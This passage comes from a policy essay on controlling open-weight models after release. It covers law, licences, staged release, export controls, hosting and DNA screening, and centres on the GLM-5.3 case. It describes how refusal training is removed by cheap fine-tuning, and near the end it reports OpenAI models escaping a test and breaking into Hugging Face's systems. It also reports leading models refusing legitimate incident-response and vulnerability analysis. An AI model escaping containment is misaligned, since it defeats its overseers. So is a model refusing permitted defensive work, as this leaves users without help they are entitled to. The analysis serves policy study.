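A similar offence for language models would be hard to write, because people use modified language models for lawful work, whereas hardly anyone has a legitimate use for a model adapted to make abuse images. Even the narrow British offence needs exemptions for police work, intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom, and the Act lets ministers permit other organisations to hold the models for testing. A ban on modified language models would need much wider exemptions, because researchers routinely remove safeguards to find out what a model can do.

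### Punishing people who remove a safeguard

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 already forbids people to circumvent a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, or to supply tools for doing so. Circumvention includes removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, which would fairly describe what people do to a model's refusals.

Refusal training probably doesn't count as such a measure, though. In 2004 a federal appeals court considered a similar claim from Lexmark, whose printers ran a check that rejected other companies' toner cartridges. The court held that the check did not control access to the printer's software, because anyone who had bought the printer could read the software directly from its memory. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can likewise read all its weights, because refusal training changes the model's answers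 without restricting access to the weights.

It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights. American copyright law requires a human author, and an automatic process sets the weights, though a developer could argue that its choice of training data was creative enough. Even if copyright applies, circumvention is unlawful only without the copyright owner's authorisation. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 allows people to modify the model, so the company would have little basis to object when they do.

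Researchers who test hosted AI systems for bias and other faults asked in 2024 for an exemption from section 1201. The US Copyright Office recommended against one, mainly because it thought their difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the statute. Section 1201 would fit much better if a developer shipped only encrypted weights, because the encryption would control access to them. Extracting the weights could then be unlawful even if it took only three minutes and cheap equipment.

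Where the statute clearly applies, it has mostly been enforced against people who supply tools to others. Film studios used it to stop the hacker magazine *2600* from posting or linking to DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, but by then many people had copied the program, and it remained easy to find. In 2022 an American court gave a 40-month prison sentence to a member of a group that sold devices for playing pirated Nintendo games. Criminal penalties apply only to people who act for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so a hobbyist who unlocks a console for their own use faces at most a lawsuit, and the company is unlikely to find out.

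A legislature could create an offence that doesn't depend on copyright. California's gun-printing bill, AB 2047, for a time made it an offence to disable a printer's block, but legislators removed that provision before they passed the bill, as the successive versions summarised in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show. LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026) records that the Assembly approved the final text by 60 votes to 18. The final text restricts the sale of printers without a block, but an owner who removes the block breaks no rule in the new law.

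### Breaking the developer's licence

Developers can also set conditions themselves. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2, released in 2024, forbids removing the model's safety measures or using it for weapons or military purposes. In the terms for its earlier Gemma models, Google reserved the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it cannot reach a copy on an offline computer.

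How far a developer can enforce a licence depends on whether copyright protects the weights. If it does, the developer can sue anyone who copies them in breach of the conditions. If it doesn't, the licence is an ordinary contract, which binds people who accepted it but not necessarily someone who got the file from a friend. In either case, the developer has to discover the breach, identify the person and decide that a lawsuit is worth the money.

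Breaches have come to light when the people responsible made them public. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on a Llama model and described it in a published paper. Meta said the use was unauthorised. People also publish modified Llama models on Hugging Face, where Meta can see them.

Licences do affect organisations with lawyers, such as hospitals and banks, which usually follow the conditions because a breach could cost them far more than the model is worth. But these organisations seldom want to remove safeguards, and any that do can choose a model like GLM-5.3, whose licence has no condition against it.

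### Making manufacturers build in a block

A rule for manufacturers is much easier to enforce, because an inspector can buy the product in a shop and test it. In 2026, New York and California both passed such laws for 3D printers, which must check each file for guns and gun parts before printing. New York's rules are in *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) and *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), both published by the State Senate.

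| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the block must do | A state working group advises, and a state agency writes the rules | The standards body ASTM, followed by the state's Department of Justice |
| What happens if no workable standard emerges | No rules until the group finds the technology feasible | The department can stop looking for a standard after 1 July 2029 |
| When the sales ban can start | One year after the agency issues its rules | After ASTM publishes a standard, on which the department has two years to issue guidance |
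| Whom the ban covers | Anyone who sells or delivers a printer without the block | Anyone who sells a printer without the block |
| Main exemption | Licensed gunsmiths approved by the attorney general | Printers used only for making props in the entertainment industry |

The two bans may never take effect. Stevenson, who writes about the 3D printing industry, considers reliable detection impossible and so predicts that ASTM will never publish a standard, which would leave California's law without effect. But *‘It’s not going to work’* (Lieb, 2026) quotes an employee of Physna, which sells shape-recognition technology, who considers the method mature and ready to use. The Association of 3D Printing supports both states' legislation, but its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that it would not work and was mainly a political statement. He expects criminals to alter their designs or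 print elsewhere.

Supporters of requiring 3D printers to block gun designs have a reasonable argument. Eleven states already prohibit 3D-printed guns, and six more require serial numbers on them, but someone with a printer and a downloaded design can easily ignore such a law. Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, points out that printers let children and convicted criminals get guns they can't buy. A block would at least make them look for a printer without one.

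It is hard to tell from the available figures whether AB 2047 would reduce crime. American police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but the federal report that Lieb cites doesn't specify how many were printed. In California, the number recovered from crimes fell by 17 per cent in 2025 and was 37 per cent lower than in 2021, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). AB 2047 was not yet law, so something else caused the decline. The same figures show that 42 per cent of the guns traced in California in 2025 came from dealers in other states, and people could bring in printers the same way.

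Britain's plan for a block on phones has a better chance of binding users, because the users are children and Apple and Google control the operating systems. The government wants the block to cover the camera and every app. Ministers began negotiating with the two companies on 8 June 2026 and decided in September that voluntary changes had not gone far enough. The government promised legislation as soon as possible but said it would reconsider if the companies solved the problem themselves.

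The government argues that a block can prevent abuse that other measures detect only afterwards. In 2024, the Internet Watch Foundation reported that 91 per cent of the online abuse reports it dealt with included material children had produced themselves. Its service for children who want pictures removed received 19 reports of sexual blackmail in 2022 and 394 in 2025. If the phone blocks the child from taking or sending the picture, a blackmailer has nothing to threaten the child with. SafeToNet's *Why Protection Belongs Inside the Device* argues that the block has to operate below the apps because children can delete an app or change a setting within minutes. SafeToNet sells such a block, but employers and parents already use the same method to keep filters in place on machines they administer.

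Members of the House of Lords had wanted a stricter duty, and in March 2026 they debated an amendment that would have required manufacturers to install "tamper-proof system software" against child abuse images within a year (*Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such a law would not make tamper-proof software technically possible. Apple and Google could come fairly close on a locked phone, but nobody could on an ordinary computer that lets its owner replace the operating system.

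Banknote detection is the safeguard with the longest record, and it is largely voluntary. A group of central banks supplies a detector for banknote images to makers of copiers, printers and software, and Adobe built it into Photoshop in 2003. The central banks keep how it works secret, but users soon noticed that Photoshop would not open pictures of money, while older versions and rival programs could still open them. According to the US Secret Service, inkjet and laser printers produced about 60 per cent of the counterfeit dollars recovered in 2013, up from less than 1 per cent two decades earlier.

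Some people still printed money at home despite the block. Printers became much better and cheaper over those years, so the block may have stopped many others from trying, but nobody knows how many fakes there would have been without it. Banknotes are also far easier to block than dangerous text, because central banks design them, can add marks for a machine to recognise, and change them only every few years.

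### Is a file of weights speech?

American laws on models must comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. The leading cases on software began in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court decided that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was expressive enough to be protected as speech, and that the licensing rule was unlawful. The court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place.

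In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the case about the magazine that posted DeCSS, the court accepted that the program was speech but still upheld the ban on posting it, because the ban targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

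In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply these cases to AI and conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which are numbers that nobody discusses one by one. In their view, weights resemble object code, the version of a program that a machine executes, and the Bernstein court did not extend protection to object code. Mark and Scher favour government approval of model releases and think courts would allow it if the procedure included safeguards for developers.

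Their conclusion is plausible but far from certain. They acknowledge that a language model's function is to produce expression, which makes function and expression hard to separate. Researchers also study weights to learn how models work, much as others study source code. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a limit on selling data about doctors' prescriptions and treated the sale as speech, so a file can qualify as speech even if it isn't prose.

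Courts have begun to rule on what weights contain in copyright disputes. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of the pictures used in training, because the weights did not store those pictures. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics. Neither decision settles whether weights are speech, but a judge may find it easier to protect them as speech if they are seen as a store of text rather than as a machine.

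A compulsory filter would be harder to defend in court than a ban on certain weights. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a language model as an extension of their own speech. A government-approved classifier that blocks answers by subject would restrict that speech based on its content, and American courts allow such restrictions only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Even the federal law on bomb-making instructions applies only to people who intend them for a violent crime or know that the recipient does, and a classifier can't detect what the user intends.

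Possession offences have limits too. In February 2025, the judge in the Wisconsin case dismissed the charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that people may keep obscene material at home. The charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending them to a minor remained, and the government appealed the dismissal. The Supreme Court does allow states to punish possession of abuse images of real children, so a ban on possessing models trained to depict a particular real child might survive even if a broader ban did not.

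### Privacy law and general monitoring

Requiring a safeguard to report its user raises a separate legal problem. American police generally need a warrant to search a computer at home. Companies can scan their customers' files without one because the Constitution's limits on searches apply to the government, not private firms. If a law compelled companies to scan, courts might treat them as agents of the government and each scan as a warrantless search. For this reason, federal law expressly does not require online services to look for child abuse images, although they must report any they discover.

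Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence, sets a similar limit in European countries. The European Court of Human Rights applied it to encryption in *Podchasov v. Russia*, decided on 13 February 2024. Russia's security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could do so only by weakening encryption for everyone. Another user, Anton Podchasov, complained that the order also threatened his privacy.

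The court agreed with him. It held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages risks forcing companies to weaken protection for all their users, which is out of proportion to the aim of catching a few of them. It also objected that Russia requires services to store everyone's messages and give the authorities access to them without adequate safeguards against abuse. The judgment doesn't stop police from investigating suspects, for example by seizing a phone with a judge's permission.

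The same reasoning would weigh heavily against a law requiring local AI programs to report prompts, because it would expose everyone who uses them. The case against requiring a filter that blocks without reporting is weaker, since a government could argue that such a filter is more like a safety feature than surveillance. Podchasov's case concerned access to communications, so it does not settle whether a law could require such a filter.

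Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty on online services to monitor the information they transmit or store. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice relied on an earlier version of the rule when it refused to make a social network filter all its users' files for pirated music. The court has since allowed orders to remove particular content and close copies of it.

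Article 8 of the Digital Services Act protects intermediaries, which carry or store information for other people. A program that runs a model offline does neither, so a mandatory filter in it would probably fall outside the ban. But in the 2012 case the court also relied on users' rights to data protection and free expression, which don't depend on whether a company is involved. A European law requiring a filter would have to respect those rights even if Article 8 did not apply.

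### Montana's right to compute

Some American legislators want to rule out such laws in advance. Montana's governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The operative section, published as the Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), covers government actions that restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes. Any that infringe on the rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest.

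This is close to the strictest test American courts use. A general requirement to run an approved classifier would probably fail the test, because it would burden every local user to reach a few. A ban on models made to produce child abuse images could well pass. The state has a compelling interest in preventing abuse, and the Act protects only lawful purposes.

The Act binds Montana's state and local authorities but can't override federal law. It doesn't stop Apple, Nvidia or Meta from including a safeguard, and a company that wanted to sell one type of machine nationwide might follow California's rules in Montana too. The Act also requires a safety measure of its own, since operators of critical infrastructure must be able to shut down AI systems that control it.

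### When a legal duty is enough

A law can make a safeguard legally binding, but the owner of the machine can still remove it. How much that matters depends on whether a breach is likely to be discovered and on what the person responsible would lose.

The law is easiest to enforce against businesses. A company that removes a compulsory filter leaves traces in its contracts, computers and emails, and a dismissed employee can report it. It also has money and a reputation to lose. For a hospital with a thousand staff, a legal duty might work nearly as well as a technical lock, even if any competent administrator could remove the filter in a minute.

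Legal duties are also useful against people who sell or publish what they make. Someone who charges for access to an unrestricted model has to find customers, and investigators can pose as customers. Penalties can make the trade smaller and riskier even if some sellers escape them. They will do less about free copies, because a volunteer in another country can publish one under a false name.

Requiring manufacturers to install a block would work better on most private owners than threatening them with punishment, because even a removable block restrains impulsive and careless users. That may be enough for the many small harms these users cause, provided the block makes few enough mistakes that ordinary users don't look for a way around it.

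The law is weakest where one undetected breach could do enormous damage. Prosecutors can charge someone who used a modified model to help make a biological weapon, but police would probably learn of the model only after an attack or an arrest for something else. Someone willing to risk life imprisonment for the attack is unlikely to be deterred by another five years for possessing the modified model.

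## Where can binding controls be placed instead?

Before anyone can run an open-weight model at home, a developer has to train it and publish the weights, and a website usually has to host them. Someone using the model to do serious harm may also need made-to-order DNA, or a target whose software has an unrepaired flaw. A government can find and penalize developers, hosting sites, DNA suppliers and software companies, so it can enforce duties on them without searching anyone's computer.

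Duties on developers have to take effect before release, because nothing a developer does afterwards reaches the copies people already have.

### Testing a tampered copy

A law could require developers to remove the refusals from a copy of a model, as an attacker would, measure what the copy can do, and publish the weights only if the results stayed below a set limit. Developers would test as if the safeguards will fail, so the results wouldn't depend on how hard the safeguards are to remove. OpenAI voluntarily ran tests of this kind before it released gpt-oss.

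Deciding how hard the testers should try is difficult. According to Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. That post-training raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, from 24.4 to 54.4. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another organisation with enough skill and computing power could have trained it in a similar way. A test that only removed GLM-5.2's refusals would have missed this potential.

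The time a model gets for each task matters too. In another of Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 105 of 869 attack-building tasks when it had two hours for each, and 130 when it had six. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a more extreme illustration, in which an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers straight away might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts at each problem. Rules that apply only above a training compute threshold can therefore miss capable models.

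Regulators would have to specify the simulated attacker's budget, as OpenAI did when it assumed an attacker with millions of dollars. Few small developers could afford such a test, so the rule might apply only to models near the frontier, or a government institute could do the testing.

In 2025 *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish a model's weights, so one company could freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. It proposes that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. The US government, by contrast, reportedly exempts American companies' open-weight models from its review of new frontier models, which is supposed to be voluntary (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). It does test Chinese open-weight models, but after their release. CAISI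 finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai had published the weights. The results could still warn defenders, but they came too late to prevent downloads.

### What followed the GLM-5.3 delay

In a staged release, the developer gives a few trusted organisations access first and publishes the weights later. Z.ai did this voluntarily with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

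According to the same article, Z.ai said it had screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training could carry over to copies of the model that people download and run themselves.

Z.ai published the full model, with 753 billion weights, on 28 August. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*, notes that the MIT licence covers only a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion weights and came out a day earlier. The full model has its own licence, which also lets people modify and sell it, but a company that hosts models for others and has annual revenue above $10 billion must first pass a security review by Z.ai. The review requirement gives Z.ai some say over the largest cloud companies but none over small hosts or private users.

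By 6 September, Hugging Face had counted 410,074 downloads of the full model and listed 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Fewer people than that probably downloaded it, since the count includes automated and repeat downloads, but nobody could have recalled the model by then.

Most public testing by outsiders came later. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October the security firm Irregular reported that the model had completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones. The model had also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers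 say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October that put the model's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and Axios reports that the company offered to scan the code of open-source projects. But defenders probably gained more from the lag between closed and open models. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, about four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and Fasano and colleagues say they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

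A compulsory version could make the last stage depend on results instead of a fixed date. The developer would have to wait until a government institute had tested a tampered copy and the makers of widely used software had fixed the flaws that copy could exploit. The weights would have to stay secret until then, because a thief could end the wait by publishing them. An Illinois law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require large developers to protect their weights against theft and tampering, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

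A staged release only delays the loss of control unless someone has the power to cancel the last stage. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people changed or used the model.

### Requiring developers to filter their data

A law could also require developers to leave text about biological weapons out of the training data. Inspectors would struggle to check the data itself, because it runs to trillions of words and developers often keep it private. They could instead retrain a copy of the model on a standard set of documents, with a fixed budget, and check whether it still does badly on the subject. This would give developers a reason to filter thoroughly, which OpenAI may not have done with gpt-oss.

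Such a duty would work better for biology than for hacking, because models also learn hacking through practice. It would have to cover every developer with a comparable model.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act already puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, including open ones. A developer who uses a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the Act's technical documentation requirements, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. GLM-5.3's full version may not qualify for the exemption because its licence has a special condition for large hosts.

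The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice suggests how to comply. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code recognises that developers can hardly monitor an open model after release and focuses on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

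The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would work against a hosted service, but the developer of an open-weight model could only take down its own download page.

The Act covers few of the people who remove safeguards. As Gomes points out, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant. The Commission's guidelines set the indicative limit at a third of the computing used to train the original model. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

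Anthropic's team used about 2,200 hours of processor time to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. Running constantly at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the top speed of Nvidia's H100, the processors would have performed about 8 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1/400 of the limit. A limit low enough to cover this would also cover hospitals and universities that fine-tune models for harmless purposes, so a rule based on what the modification does to the model would suit the problem better than one based on computing.

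### US export controls

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

The government has since used export controls against hosted models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The government later reversed the order.

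The legal basis was doubtful. A Harvard Law Review blog essay asks whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from abroad. According to Lawfare, export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online services, but the House of Representatives passed a bill in January that would extend them to such use.

Publishing weights for anyone to download looks more like an export than answering a question does. But American export rules exclude published information, so to control weights this way the government would have to narrow that exclusion and defend the change in court. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech.

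Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. A licence requirement could stop an American company from publishing a model, but not Z.ai or Moonshot AI, which make the strongest open-weight models. Just Security argues that controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when open releases and the people who adapt them are spread around the world.

### Hosting sites and registries

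After a model is released, the sites where people find it are the easiest organisations to regulate. A law could require Hugging Face to check the identity of anyone who publishes a powerful model, or to remove modified copies when an authority asks. EU law already requires hosting services to deal with reports of illegal content. Most modified copies are legal, though, so a legislature would first have to decide which ones to ban.

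Three accounts made about half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so a rule for accounts that repackage models in bulk would have a quick effect. The rule could bar them from repackaging modified versions of the most capable models. Others could take over the work, since the software is free, but perhaps less reliably. A site can also calculate a fingerprint of a banned file and block exact copies, but compressing the model changes the file, so the site would have to recognise each new version separately.

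People could still get banned models from Chinese sites or directly from one another, so removing them from a main site would mostly affect people who use whatever is easiest to find. 10a Labs' findings suggest there may be many such people.

Gomes also suggests registries that record where a model came from. An entry could show who modified a model and whether anyone tested its refusals afterwards. This would help a hospital avoid a bad copy, but someone looking for a model without refusals might use the registry to find one.

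### Cloud companies

Governments could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent powerful computers, as banks must identify people who open accounts. Ansari discusses proposals by Egan, Heim and others that would also have these companies keep records and cut off customers who break the rules. The idea suits training better than everyday use, because a company that trains a large model rents thousands of processors for weeks, while people who use models send huge numbers of small, often automated requests.

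A company that rents out a bare server knows who pays for it but usually not which model runs on it. To find out, the company would have to inspect the server, which might contain the customer's medical records or trade secrets. If the customer uses confidential computing, which cloud companies sell as a privacy feature, the company can't look inside at all.

Duties on cloud companies also don't cover anyone who buys a computer big enough to run the model. A common four-bit version of the full GLM-5.3 is 467 gigabytes. Cornelißen calculates that it would just fit on an Apple Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, which costs a little over €10,000. That is too much for most hobbyists, but a small business could afford it.

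Ansari's survey rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and finds that the technology underlying 15 of them is already in production at a major provider. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed exactly on five and was slightly more cautious about the other two.

But the ratings are based on evidence from four commercial providers. They cover whether the technology is available, while Ansari separately assesses how well it resists an opponent. The favourable assessment holds only if the deployer, the organisation running the model, cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. No control was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, but controls that a platform runs separately can survive it.

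Ansari treats running models locally as a gap in the survey's coverage and doesn't rate it separately. A person who runs a model at home is both deployer and user, so a control that needs the deployer's cooperation binds them only if they choose. The finding that 15 of 20 technologies are in production therefore supports rules for hosted services but does little to support rules for local users.

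### Businesses and liability

Most people will probably use open-weight models through products that businesses have built on them. A law could require these businesses to keep a working filter, test their own versions of the model and report serious failures. If a bank accidentally weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, the bank can find and repair the fault, which the original developer cannot do.

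Liability gives businesses a reason to take such care even without detailed rules. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as the manufacturer. Gomes argues that this could make companies responsible for modified models they deploy.

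The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would not normally apply to a hobbyist who uploads a modified copy. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a company that loses money in a cyberattack cannot. Claimants must also link their injury to a defect in the product. If a burglar used a model at home to plan the crime, the victim is unlikely to learn which model it was.

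Some of these gaps would narrow if the original developers were liable for harm done with modified copies. Developers would then have to weigh the possible cost before release, and insurers might demand tests before agreeing to cover them. But courts would have to decide how much of the harm was due to the model and how much to the criminal. A foreign developer might ignore the judgment, and a small one might go bankrupt long before paying for a disaster. Gomes accepts that liability influences commercial organisations but that it does little about misuse by people with no business at stake.

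### DNA orders, software repairs and prosecution

A person who gets instructions from a model may still need materials. To make some dangerous viruses or toxins, they would need DNA, which many laboratories order from specialist companies. A supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. These checks work the same way whether the customer got help from a hosted model, a modified open-weight model or a textbook.

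Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, though the Trump administration ordered a revision the following year. The most obvious gap is that a customer refused by one company can try another that doesn't screen. A law that covered every supplier would close that gap, but it would also have to cover the machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

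AI can also make screening harder. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that protein-design software could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that some screening programs missed them. After updates, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Screening therefore needs regular updates, and it doesn't address threats that require no DNA.

For cyberattacks, the corresponding measure is to repair software before an attacker can exploit it. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a short window in which defenders can prepare. After a flaw is found, someone has to write the repair, and then every user has to install it. In Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox, GLM-5.3 worked out attacks from repairs that had not yet reached users, which shows the danger of a long gap between writing a repair and installing it.

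Governments can put duties on software makers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which is due to apply from December 2027, requires them to fix vulnerabilities and supply security updates. The Act will not protect machines whose owners never update them, and old equipment in hospitals and factories may no longer have a manufacturer to fix it.

Prosecutors can charge an attacker with fraud, hacking or murder without proving anything about the model's safeguards. This avoids punishing novelists and researchers who use modified copies lawfully. But it helps victims only after they have been harmed, and it won't deter attackers who expect to stay anonymous or who live beyond the reach of the courts.

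### How the controls compare

| Control | Who has the duty | What it can stop | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a tampered copy | Developer | Publication of a model that fails | Abilities the testers didn't bring out; developers in other countries |
| Staged release | Developer | Misuse while defenders prepare | Misuse after the last stage |
| Data filtering | Developer | Easy access to specialist knowledge | Knowledge an attacker can put back; most hacking skills |
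| EU AI Act | Developers, and people who make very large modifications | Release in the EU without risk assessment | Cheap removal of refusals; copies already downloaded |
| US export controls | American developers | Publication, if the law changes | Foreign models |
| Hosting rules | Model-sharing sites | Easy discovery of modified copies | Foreign sites and private sharing |
| Cloud rules | Companies that rent out computers | Anonymous rental of powerful servers | Privately owned machines |
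| Deployment rules and liability | Businesses | Careless products | Hobbyists and anonymous criminals |
| DNA screening | DNA suppliers and machine makers | Purchase of dangerous sequences | Suppliers without screening; threats that need no DNA |
| Software repair | Software makers and users | Attacks on known flaws | Unknown flaws and machines nobody updates |
| Prosecution | The person who does the harm | Further crimes, and some first ones | People police can't identify or deter |

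Only the controls in the first five rows could affect what a local model can do or when people get it. The rest make the model harder to obtain, run or use for harm, without changing the model itself.

### Does restriction move use out of sight?

Gomes' main objection to restricting open weights is that people without a lawful alternative may turn to informal channels or to providers in countries with weaker rules, where authorities can see less of what they do. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that export controls may push developers into other jurisdictions.

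As evidence, Gomes cites the smuggling of restricted chips and a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner. In the survey, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had prohibited. This shows that many bans are broken, but not how many employees obeyed them. Employees could also reach the prohibited tools simply by visiting a website. But if a developer never publishes a model, people can switch only to another model that is about as good.

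Displacement is therefore a stronger objection to some rules than to others. Banning modified copies from Hugging Face could send people to sites that keep no records. Delaying a new model's release displaces little existing use, because only the company and its partners have the weights. Gomes expects governments could observe more use by combining restrictions with subsidised access to monitored cloud services, though people who want to avoid oversight would still leave.

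Gomes also points out that fine-tuning can remove refusals from some hosted models. In a 2024 study, Qi and colleagues did this through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But a provider can screen the training data or close the customer's account.

### Models from other countries

A government can stop its own companies from publishing a model but can't recall one that a foreign company has published. If the United States had banned American open-weight models in July 2026, GLM-5.3 would still have appeared in August. American users might have become more dependent on Chinese developers. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines whether a country could implement a ban on open-weight models and what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on.

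Supporters of restrictions can reply that few organisations train models near the frontier, and that most of them are in the United States and China. An agreement between those two governments could therefore cover most of these organisations. China already applies its generative AI rules to both open and closed models, according to *Beyond the Binary*, although the rules deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Each side would still have to trust the other not to gain from a secret exception, and the agreement would need to expand as more countries learned to train such models.

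Smaller countries worry instead about access to computing power. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors needed for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters. A country that can't train a large model can download one, adapt it to its languages and run it without sending citizens' data abroad.

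The June order against Anthropic gave these countries a concrete reason for concern, because one letter from Washington led to the loss of two models worldwide. Lawfare reports that the episode damaged foreign users' trust even after the government reversed the order. The American defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open weights so they could "control their fate". CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* examines what the loss of open models could mean for AI sovereignty.

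Most government services and businesses don't need a model that can build cyberattacks, so a limit on only the most dangerous models would leave them plenty to use. But if the United States and China set that limit alone, smaller countries would still depend on decisions they couldn't influence. The limit would also affect those countries' security agencies, which may need the strongest models for defence. Giving the agencies a copy under strict conditions would reduce the problem, but it would also create more places from which someone could steal the weights.

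### What defenders and researchers would lose

In July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups asked American policymakers not to restrict open weights too early. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that they accepted that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, which profit from the wide use of open models, but also OpenAI, which sells access to closed ones.

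According to Axios, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face investigated with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 because leading American models had declined to help due to their safeguards. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) describes GLM-5.2 as part of the effort to contain the attack. Cornelißen mentions an open-source programmer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in their own software.

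Researchers who study how models work internally also need the weights. UK AISI says some of its own safety research depends on them.

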